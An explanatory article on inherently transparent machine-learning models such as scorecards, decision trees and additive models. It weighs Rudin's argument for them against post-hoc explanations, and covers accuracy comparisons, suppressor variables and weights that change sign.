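# What counts as an inherently transparent model, and why it depends on the audience and the purpose of the explanation

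## What is an inherently transparent model?

An inherently transparent model is a machine-learning model that its makers expect people to understand by reading it. Its structure serves as the explanation, so nobody has to produce a separate one afterwards. Standard examples are short scorecards, small decision trees and additive models. Such models are also called "interpretable by design", "ante-hoc interpretable" or "white box". The opposite is a black box, a model that people cannot follow. Criminologists and doctors were adding up point scores by hand decades before computers could learn such scores from data. Researchers dispute how much people learn from reading a transparent model, and whether a statistician learns the same amount as an applicant denied a loan because of it.

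In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt warns that the field has no agreed definitions for its terms. Mittelstadt reserves "transparency" for information about the people and institutions around a system, such as how they designed and tested it and who governs it, and prefers "interpretability" for the workings of the model itself. Many computer scientists use both words for the workings of the model, and "inherently transparent" follows that usage.

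### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Most of the debate concerns supervised learning. Developers collect past cases, each pairing an input (such as the details of a loan application) with the correct output (whether the borrower repaid). A training procedure then adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs for those cases come close to the recorded ones. The result is a function $f$ that gives an output for any new input. Developers test it on cases not used in training and, if it does well enough, add a decision rule, such as refusing every applicant whose predicted risk is above a threshold. After training, the model is a fixed piece of arithmetic. Somebody who wants to understand it can study the arithmetic itself or apply a separate procedure to the finished model.

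Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls these two routes transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Three post-hoc methods are common. LIME, presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016), explains one prediction of any model by training a small readable model, a local surrogate, to imitate the original on inputs close to the one being explained. SHAP, presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is a feature attribution method, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one particular prediction. Counterfactual explanations, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes for automated decisions, state what would have to differ in the input for the output to change.

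All three are local, meaning they concern one output at a time or a small neighbourhood of inputs, whereas reading the model is meant to give a global understanding of what it does for every input it could receive. The word "explanation" can also mislead, because researchers often use it for the surrogate itself. Mittelstadt suggests treating a surrogate as a tool from which people can derive explanatory statements about the original model. A surrogate is an approximation and can be wrong about the model it imitates. Rudin (2018) begins with this problem when arguing for models that need no surrogate in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

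### The usual members of the class

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model by the way people build it. It obeys a set of constraints, different from one domain to the next, that make it easier for humans to understand. In practice the developer asks the training procedure to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\text{average error on the training cases} \; + \; C \times \text{penalty for being hard to read}$$

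For a decision tree, the penalty can be the number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives its answer. If the error is the share of cases the tree gets wrong and $C$ is 0.01, the developer is willing to give up one percentage point of accuracy on the training data to remove one leaf.

The plainest model in the class is the linear model:

$$f(x) = \beta + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

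Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the inputs, each weight $w_i$ sets how much its input counts, and $\beta$ is a starting value. A scorecard is a linear model with few terms and small whole numbers for weights, so that people can work out the score without a computer. Rudin and colleagues give an example that doctors can use to screen for sleep apnea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and another 2 if the index reaches 40, but loses 6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point may need testing. A woman of 65 with hypertension and an index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 and screens positive. Without the hypertension she would score 0 and screen negative.

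A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until a leaf gives the prediction. A rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, so it can be written as a series of if-then rules that the user tries in order, stopping at the first that fits. Rudin gives an example based on arrest records from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20; otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. The list looks like a detective's rule of thumb, but an algorithm selected it from an enormous number of possible lists.

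Additive models loosen the linear form. Each input still makes its own separate contribution, but the contribution can follow any curve:

$$f(x) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

To read such a model, a person plots each $f_i$. In a model that predicts diabetes, one plot shows how the risk changes with blood glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test. A generalised additive model also passes the sum through a fixed transformation, often to turn it into a probability. Every scorecard is a linear model, and every linear model is an additive one. Trees differ from these models because they handle interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Some researchers also want to include certain neural networks, if their designers built them to be transparent.

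### A credit scorecard

Suppose that a lender, an invented one, decides on loans with three questions.

| Question | Points for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Has the applicant missed a payment in the last year? | 3 |
| Is the applicant's debt above 40% of income? | 2 |
| Is the applicant's account under two years old? | 1 |

The lender refuses anyone with 4 points or more. One applicant missed a payment in the spring, has debt equal to 45% of income and has had the account for five years. The missed payment adds 3 points, the debt adds 2 and the account adds none, so the total is 5 and the lender refuses. A counterfactual explanation is easy to find by hand: if the debt had been 40% of income or less, the total would have been 3 and the applicant would have had the loan.

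If $m$, $d$ and $a$ are the three answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is $S = 3m + 2d + a$, which is linear in the answers. It is additive but not linear in the underlying amounts, because the contribution of debt is a step, with 0 points up to 40% of income and 2 points above that. Applicants with debt at 41% and 90% of income get the same 2 points.

### Three senses of "transparent"

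Lipton found that authors who called a model transparent meant at least three different things.

Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The credit card example meets this standard easily. People can disagree about what counts as reasonable, but human patience and memory are so limited that a list of ten thousand rules fails by any standard. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also notes that simulatability could mean being able to follow a single prediction or being able to grasp the whole model. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million leaves, yet any single applicant passes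 through only twenty questions. A loan officer could check one decision in a few minutes and never get an overview of the tree.

A model is decomposable if a person can understand what each input, parameter and step of the calculation means. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The inputs must therefore be meaningful to begin with. The credit card example also seems to meet this requirement at first, though Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can change depending on which other inputs are included.

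The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Lipton points out that for linear models, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on unseen data. He could find no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most current AI. Their training procedures work very well in practice, but nobody could promise in advance that they would work on a new problem.

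A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. A linear model with ten thousand plainly named inputs has a well-understood training process and a label for each weight, but nobody can simulate it. Anyone with a calculator can simulate a linear model with five inputs, but if each input is a complex statistical blend of account movements, they will have no idea what the five numbers stand for.

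Small decision trees often lack transparency in how they are trained. The usual procedures are greedy: they pick the best-looking split and never go back to repair a bad choice. As a result, Rudin and colleagues write, nobody can tell how far the finished tree falls short of the best possible one. In their example from a classic test dataset, CART, a greedy method from 1984, grew a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of the test cases correctly. A newer method, which searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with 9 leaves that classified 73.2% correctly. Someone could inspect every branch of the larger tree without learning that a smaller, more accurate one existed. Calling this a lack of transparency perhaps stretches Lipton's term, since the steps of the greedy procedure are simple and only the quality of its result is unknown.

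It can also be unclear how a scorecard's points were chosen. According to Rudin and colleagues, some medical scores came from expert judgement without any data, and others from fitting a linear model and rounding its weights. Rounding turns weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and many smaller ones into 5, 6 and a row of zeros, even if the small weights together contributed a good part of the prediction. Someone reading the finished card can't see what rounding removed. Similarly, an applicant can't learn from the invented lender's card why a missed payment counts for 3 points rather than 2.

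### Two ways of grasping a model

Lipton's senses describe what somebody might want from a transparent model, but not which features of a linear model or a tree make it so easy to understand. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examined the textbook cases to find out. He asks only how people understand the function $f$ of a finished model, and sets aside both the training and the fit between the model and the world. On his account, grasping a function means being able to predict how the output will change if an input changes, or to picture the function's general shape.

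He lists four helpful properties of linear models. The graph is flat, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The parameters translate directly into behaviour, since each weight is the strength of one input. The model is additive, so a person can consider each input's contribution separately and then add the contributions together. Finally, the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, which is true only of linear models. A person can therefore learn how an input behaves across the whole model by testing it at one point. For example, if 1,000 euros more income raises one customer's credit limit by 50 euros, it does so for every customer, whatever their other details.

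A tree has none of this. Its function is

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i \cdot I(x \in R_i)$$

where the $R_i$ are regions into which the tree divides all possible inputs, $c_i$ is the constant output in region $R_i$, and $I$ equals 1 if the input lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The output stays put within a region and then jumps at the border. What happens in one region is no guide at all to what happens in the next. Trees are easy to grasp for other reasons: the output in each region is a single number, and a short chain of yes-or-no questions describes each region completely. In a linear model the reader starts from one spot and works up to the whole. In a tree the reader has to begin with the whole, the map of the regions, and work down to the values.

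Räz treats linear models and small decision trees as two separate paradigms of interpretability, and his argument is hard to refute. If a single mathematical property made functions easy to understand, linear models and small trees should share it. But the function a small tree computes is generally not linear, smooth or continuous, and it need not be monotonic. With continuous inputs, the only functions that belong to both families are constant functions, which give the same output for every input.

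The credit scorecard can be understood both as a linear model and as a small decision tree. Its score is linear, so a missed payment adds 3 points for every applicant. Its three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and the lender refuses the loan in the three where a missed payment comes with high debt, a young account or both. As a tree, the card first checks for a missed payment, and if there is none, the loan is approved. Otherwise, the lender refuses if the debt is above 40%, and if it isn't, the decision depends on the age of the account. The tree makes it obvious that an applicant with no missed payment always gets the loan, which most people would not notice from the column of points. However, only the points show how close an applicant came to the threshold.

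Additive models fall between the two. Each input still contributes separately, but its effect need not be constant, so the reader has to look at every curve along its full length. Räz uses such comparisons to identify four dimensions along which a model gets harder to grasp: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how nonlinear the effect of a single input can be, and how complicated the interactions are. These dimensions do not form a single scale. A small tree can contain interactions among several inputs and still be easy to follow, while an additive model with no interactions can be hard to follow because it consists of thirty irregular curves. Lipton had suspected that a term with so many meanings might be ill-defined. Räz disagrees and compares interpretability with mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods, yet people can check clearly enough whether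 a given proof works.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Everything so far assumes that the reader can inspect the model, which is often not possible. Rudin defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that its owner keeps secret. A model can be both.

The standard example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret. Based on the published documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if its owner released it. That may be generous, since the formula uses more than 130 factors and would take a person hours to work through. Still, secrecy differs from complexity, and the difference has practical consequences. Outsiders can see which inputs a complicated public model uses and examine it piece by piece,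 but they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple secret one. Rudin adds that secrecy encourages complexity, because competitors could work out a very short formula from its outputs, and a company that sells predictions has reason to make that difficult.

If the invented lender keeps its scorecard secret, the model is a black box to the applicant with 5 points, even though it is simple enough for a ten-year-old to use. Publishing the scorecard would solve this completely, but a neural network with a billion parameters can remain just as hard to follow when anyone can download it for free.

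A real credit score has recently become more like the invented card. The German credit bureau SCHUFA now scores consumers from 100 to 999 on twelve criteria, with points that anybody can add up. The twelve criteria replace about 250 data points in the older method, according to PwC Legal, and a consumer with no payment disruptions on file gets 264 points for that alone. SCHUFA describes the result as the world's first completely transparent credit score. It went live on 17 March 2026 (BIIA, *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, 2026). The consumer federation vzbv (2026) quotes a consumer in Bavaria who complained a week later that the fall in their score was neither transparent nor justified.

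## Why choose a transparent model over an explained black box?

A lender that wants to tell applicants why it refused them can use a scorecard, or it can keep a more complicated model and attach a LIME or SHAP explanation to every decision. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical treatment, a readable model such as a scorecard is almost always the better choice. She reasons that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, that a readable model needs no such explanation, and that switching to one usually sacrifices little or no accuracy. Her argument depends most on the last claim, because few hospitals would accept much less accurate diagnoses in exchange for a readable model.

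### Why an added explanation must be wrong somewhere

A black box can be explained with a surrogate, a readable model that imitates it. If the surrogate gave the same output as the black box for every input, people could use the surrogate and discard the black box. So if the black box is necessary, the surrogate must differ from it for some inputs. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, Rudin writes, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong have no good reason to trust any of them.

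*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a formal version of this. It measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, written $K$. If $K(g) < K(f) - c$, where $c$ is a fixed constant, then $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for at least one input $x$. Otherwise, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, and $f$ would be no more complex than $g$. However, the theorem guarantees only one disagreement, possibly on an input that never occurs. Program length is also a poor measure of what people can follow. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every continuation would fit on a page, but nobody could follow how it chose a move.

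The argument works against surrogates, which give an output for every input, but not against a single true statement about the black box. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had $1,000 less debt. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the debt on her application and running the model again, and the statement can be exactly right even if the model is unreadable. Rudin objects to such counterfactual explanations for a different reason. There are usually several, and the useful one describes the change this applicant would find easiest to make, but the lender doesn't know which change that is.

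A surrogate can match a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produces them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a secret risk score used by courts, of racial bias, after fitting a linear model to the scores in which race was an important input. Rudin replies that the real formula may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can reproduce many of the scores by using race where the original uses age and past offences.

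Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. Rudin shows a dog photograph whose saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

A transparent model doesn't need a second model to explain it. The reader sees the calculation itself, so the explanation is faithful by construction. A judge who can read the formula can see what it leaves out and allow for it. COMPAS, for example, doesn't take into account how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Mistakes are also easier to avoid in a short calculation. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, the chance of at least one error on a form is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. For a form with three answers, it is about 3%.

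### Why a simple model might do as well

Rudin's case for the accuracy of simple models starts from the fact that data rarely single out one best model. She calls the collection of all models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event:

$$\{\, f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{lowest error found} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

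Here $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy that the developer will accept. With a limited number of past cases, many different functions can fall within this margin. If the set of these functions is large and varied, it probably contains some simple ones.

The word "probably" is needed because a large set could still consist entirely of complicated models. Rudin presents the idea as a conjecture. Her evidence is that random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform about equally well on the same data despite their very different forms. In her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance also differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and correcting them. Even where a good simple model exists, finding it can be extremely demanding.

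If the conjecture holds widely, the burden of proof shifts to sellers of black boxes. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models did on the same task.

### Arrests in Florida and deaths from pneumonia

Rudin's main example is the three-rule list that predicts arrests from age, sex and past offences. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found it in data from Broward County, Florida. According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on that data. CORELS took less than a minute to find the list and prove that it has the best available balance between errors and length on the training data.

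The comparison is a weaker test of the conjecture than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS around a questionnaire instead of using machine learning. Matching it therefore doesn't show that a short list can do as well as the best complicated algorithm. But Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well, whichever definition of reoffending researchers use. That suggests a limit on how accurately anyone can predict arrests from such data.

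The pneumonia case involved a fault that accuracy figures could not reveal. In the 1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.) But another method in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

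Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that relied on this pattern to send them home would have put them in great danger. Nobody could be sure what similar patterns the neural networks had learned, so the project chose logistic regression for use with patients.

Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained an additive model, with extra terms for some pairs of inputs, on data from 14,199 patients. Asthma had its own term, so an expert could see that the term lowered the predicted risk and could remove or correct it without changing the rest of the model. The readable model was no less accurate in this case, with an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest and 0.84 for logistic regression.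 Testing a black box on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma rule, because the rule made predictions for those patients more accurate.

### How large is the accuracy gap?

Rudin limited her claim mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as the columns of a spreadsheet. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 such datasets, and found that neither consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets, but their advantage shrank over time.

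Many of these comparisons were small. The review counts a dataset as large from about 2,800 rows and a network from about 150 parameters. Results also depended heavily on who ran the comparison. For the most common error measure, differences between papers accounted for about three quarters of the variation not explained by the recorded characteristics of the datasets and networks.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a more controlled comparison, with 51 datasets selected from 1,053 and every model carefully tuned. Its additive model is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which can also include terms for pairs of inputs. The table shows the EBM between a linear model and two black boxes.

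| Model | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |
| EBM (additive, with pairs) | 1292 | 14.4% |
| CatBoost (many decision trees added together) | 1489 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |

Elo ratings work as in chess, and a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. CatBoost's lead of 197 points over the EBM means that it should win about three times in four. Improvability measures the size of the defeats. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the formula for one dataset:

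$$\frac{\text{model's error} - \text{lowest error of any model}}{\text{model's error}} \times 100\%$$

On average, the best model for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 7.6% less than CatBoost. The EBM, an additive model, often did worse but usually not by much, while the plain linear model did far worse. The EBM's result slightly overstates how well readable models perform, because it comes from combining several tuned versions, which would be harder to read than one.

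Black boxes have improved since then. The leaders are now foundation models for tables, which are neural networks trained on huge numbers of artificial datasets before being used on a real one. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) puts CatBoost's improvability on the 51 datasets at 16.1%, about twice the 2025 figure, because the best models are now further ahead of it. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports standings in which TabPFN-3.5 has a rating of 1,859 in a field of 99 methods. An additive model that already trailed CatBoost has presumably fallen further behind the leaders.

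Additive models have also improved, and they may cope better with unfamiliar cases. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model that includes pairs of inputs on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into classes. They then trained it on data with a whole region of inputs missing and tested it on that region. On 18 of the 22 datasets they compared, its accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, another method that adds many trees together. The average advantage was 0.25 in $R^2$, the share of variation that a model accounts for, but two datasets contributed more than half of the total advantage, and the median was 0.12.

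These accurate additive models are harder to read than the textbook kind. Dimitriadis and colleagues use every pair of inputs because they found that a version without pairs did worse. With 20 inputs, that means 20 curves and 190 surfaces to inspect. Koike (2026) says in *BAM* that the surfaces in typical models of this type are too irregular for practitioners to interpret meaningfully or check against what they know. Koike's alternative allows only one simple shape, a lopsided bell, for each pair. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with them. Some of the accuracy given up for transparency is therefore lost in moving from additive models that merely have the right form to ones that people can read.

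The performance gap between transparent models and black boxes is widest where many inputs interact at once, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. The gap varies by dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), which scores models on a measure that gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scores 0.70 and the black box XGBoost 0.72. On another, logistic regression scores 0.22, a decision tree 0.45 and XGBoost 0.64. Averages hide this variation, so a developer has to try both kinds of model on the problem at hand, much as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

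Simple models are not a serious alternative for images and language. Rudin acknowledges that deep neural networks brought major gains in image recognition, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into them. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that Rudin's advice came from a time when developers could still choose their model. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, have since removed that choice in many areas: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree."

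### Rudin's own definition

How often an accurate interpretable model exists also depends on what counts as interpretable. Rudin says there can be no general definition, because the right constraints differ between domains. She writes that these constraints usually make the model "useful to someone" or keep it consistent with what people know about the subject. Developers might require that predicted risk never fall as a certain input rises, that inputs contribute separately, or that the model obey the laws of physics. For tabular data, limiting the number of terms often helps, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. For photographs, a short list of pixels would be meaningless, so Rudin starts from how experts explain recognising a bird, by pointing to its head or throat and comparing it with a typical example.

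On this view, interpretability depends a good deal on context. Developers need to know the field before they can decide what to build, and if several models fit equally well, Rudin would let an expert in the field pick the most interpretable. But "useful to someone" doesn't specify who. A judge, a defendant and a statistician auditing the court all belong to the same domain, and a model that suits one may not suit the others.

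A model can also meet one half of the definition but not the other. The models Koike criticises are additive, as the definition allows, but practitioners still can't make sense of them. Rudin's answer is that interpretability forms a spectrum, from models with a few light restrictions to fully transparent ones, where people understand how all the variables work together.

### Explanations as idealisations

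The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives a different answer. He argues that people can still learn from it, because many good scientific models are false in the same way. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. For example, the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. Physicists have a more accurate equation that includes the interactions, but students who learn the simple law still come to understand something about gases.

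On Fleisher's view, LIME idealises in three useful ways. Its linear surrogate is simple enough to follow. It gives many inputs a weight of zero, which treats them as unimportant to the decision, just as the ideal gas law treats interactions between molecules as unimportant. It also covers only small changes to the input, which are the ones a loan applicant could realistically make. Fleisher argues that nothing in principle prevents a surrogate from giving people real understanding. He does not claim that current methods work well, and he admits that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which inputs mattered most.

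The reply weakens Rudin's argument. A surrogate that is wrong for some inputs can still be useful, just as the gas law is useful although it fails at high pressure. But physicists know where the gas law fails. Developers can look for a surrogate's failures by comparing its answers with the black box's on as many inputs as they like. An applicant can't do this, and high average agreement doesn't help her if her own explanation is wrong.

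ProPublica's model of COMPAS shows how an apparent idealisation can mislead. It was simple, left out most of the 130 factors and drew attention to one pattern of public interest, but it may have identified the wrong cause. Fleisher treats those first three features only as evidence of a good idealisation, which must also pass tests. The obvious test is to change one input at a time and see whether the score changes, but outsiders could not do that with a secret formula. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, restate Rudin's point to allow for such cases, saying that a surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts verify a black box's predictions than rely on explanations of them.

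The comparison with science has a further weakness. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) ask whether an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it together justify a claim about how the world works. In their example, neural networks detected a viral infection in chest X-rays, and saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right. The markers predicted illness only because the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was faithful throughout, but recognising the markers as a fault required outside knowledge about the images.

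Oh and Jin argue that better accuracy and greater faithfulness can never close the gap between explaining a model and explaining the disease. Two models can give the same output for every input and still work differently inside, so a perfect description of one need not describe the disease. At most, an explanation suggests how the disease might work, and researchers must then test the suggestion by other means. This doesn't undermine Fleisher's central claim, since a refused applicant wants to understand the lender's model rather than the causes of default. But scientists accepted the gas law because measurements of gases supported it, and a surrogate's agreement with a black box can't replace such measurements.

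Oh and Jin write only about post-hoc explanations, but their argument applies equally to transparent models, whose explanations are perfectly faithful. The asthma term in the pneumonia model showed exactly what the model computed, but it was dangerous to use for deciding who could safely go home. Doctors could recognise the problem because they already knew where hospitals sent patients with asthma.

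## Do the parts of a simple model mean what they seem to mean?

Doctors could find the asthma rule in the pneumonia model because asthma had its own term. People who recommend transparent models usually rely on this kind of reading. They assume that a weight shows how much an input matters, a curve shows how risk changes with an input, and a path through a tree shows why a case got its answer. Each of these readings can be wrong, even if the model is tiny and the reader does the arithmetic correctly.

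### A large weight on a useless input

Suppose somebody wants to estimate a quantity $z$ from two measurements. One picks up $z$ together with a disturbance $d$, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Let $z$ and $d$ be independent, each with a variance of 1. A linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ then gives

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 z + (w_1 + w_2)\, d$$

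This equals $z$ in every case only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. The best model is therefore $x_1 - x_2$. It never makes an error, and it gives the two inputs equally large weights. But $x_2$ is just $d$, which is independent of $z$, so its correlation with the target is zero. The correlation for the other input is

$$\text{corr}(x_1, z) = \frac{\text{cov}(z+d,\; z)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(z+d)\,\text{var}(z)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

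Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it carries no information about the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. On its own, $x_1$ accounts for half of the variance in $z$ and $x_2$ for none, but together they account for all of it.

In an example from brain research, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine one sensor that records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of where the brain signal comes from would wrongly place its source at both sensors. They warn that a surgeon who used such a map to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In a second example, the best model gives the uninformative sensor, whose correlation with the target is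 0.04, twice the weight of the informative one, whose correlation is 0.83. The weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how large the misleading weight can get. They let both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$ between the two. Only $x_1$ contains the target. The weights of the best linear classifier then satisfy

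$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The ratio depends only on the noise, and it has no upper limit. If the noise in $x_1$ varies ten times as much as the noise in $x_2$, and the correlation is 0.5, the useless input gets five times the weight of the useful one.

Suppressors can also turn up in ordinary medical data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. With invented numbers, the marker might look like this:

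| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 60 |
| Men | 60 | 70 |

A reading of 60 means that a woman is ill but a man is healthy. A good model subtracts 10 from every man's reading and then diagnoses the disease at 60 or above, which correctly classifies ill and healthy people of both sexes. An auditor who saw a weight of −10 for men might conclude that men get this disease less often, or that the model underdiagnoses them. Both conclusions would be false if the disease is equally common in both sexes. Deleting the term to make the model fairer would do harm, because the model could no longer distinguish ill women from healthy men.

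Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) raise the same problem for hiring in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another input. The weight can look the same in both cases, so an auditor has to know how the data were generated to tell them apart.

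In this example, it is even hard to say whether the model uses $x_2$. The formula contains $x_2$, but the output is $z$, which is statistically independent of $x_2$. If the patient's heart beats harder, both sensors register the change and the output stays the same, but if a clerk changes only the number entered for $x_2$, the output changes. A counterfactual explanation describes the clerk's kind of change, so it can be exactly right about the model and still be useless to somebody who wants to change $z$. Lipton describes a similar problem with credit scores. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which improves their debt ratio but doesn't make them any better at repaying loans.

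For linear models, Haufe and Meinecke's team proposed interpreting the covariance between each input and the model's output instead of the weights. In the first example the output is $z$, so the covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, as it should be. This correction has spread in brain imaging. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses it to avoid misinterpreting the weights. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* reports that most earlier studies had interpreted the weights or the selected inputs directly, and gives head movement in the scanner as an example of a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the problem in non-linear models.

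The correction requires the data as well as the model. The same weights, 1 and −1, should be interpreted differently if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each carries its own information about the target. Readers can't tell from the formula which case applies, so publishing it is not enough for this purpose.

Post-hoc explanations such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals don't solve the problem either. Wilming and Kieslich's team found that all three give some importance to the suppressor. The few methods that gave it none all explicitly used the statistics of the training data. These findings are consistent with Rudin's preference for readable models over explained black boxes, but readable models have no advantage on this problem.

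*Scrutinizing XAI* overstates its case when it concludes that such cases refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. The derivations prove that weights can mislead but not how often they do, and Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target. Their argument also depends on defining an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. An engineer deciding which sensor to remove would be right to call $x_2$ important, because the model would be less accurate without it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues concede that models with few inputs help because they have fewer weights to investigate, though any of the remaining inputs could still be a suppressor.

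### A weight that changes sign

Lipton has another doubt about weights, which is that they depend on the company an input keeps. His example is the link between flu vaccination and the risk of flu, which can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Suppose that a town has 1,000 old and 1,000 young residents, with these invented rates of flu:

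| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% of 800 people | 30% of 200 people |
| Young | 4% of 200 people | 6% of 800 people |
| Everyone | 16.8% of 1,000 people | 10.8% of 1,000 people |

Vaccinated people get flu less often in both age groups. But most of them are old, and old people get flu more often, so vaccinated people have the higher rate overall. A linear model with vaccination as its only input gives vaccination a weight of +6 percentage points. If the developer adds age group as an input and refits the model, that weight becomes −6.

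Both models are tiny, and each is the best possible fit for its inputs. The weight of +6 correctly describes a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated residents, but it is a mistake to read it as the effect of the vaccine. A reader who knows about the missing input can avoid this mistake, but a published formula doesn't list the inputs its developers left out.

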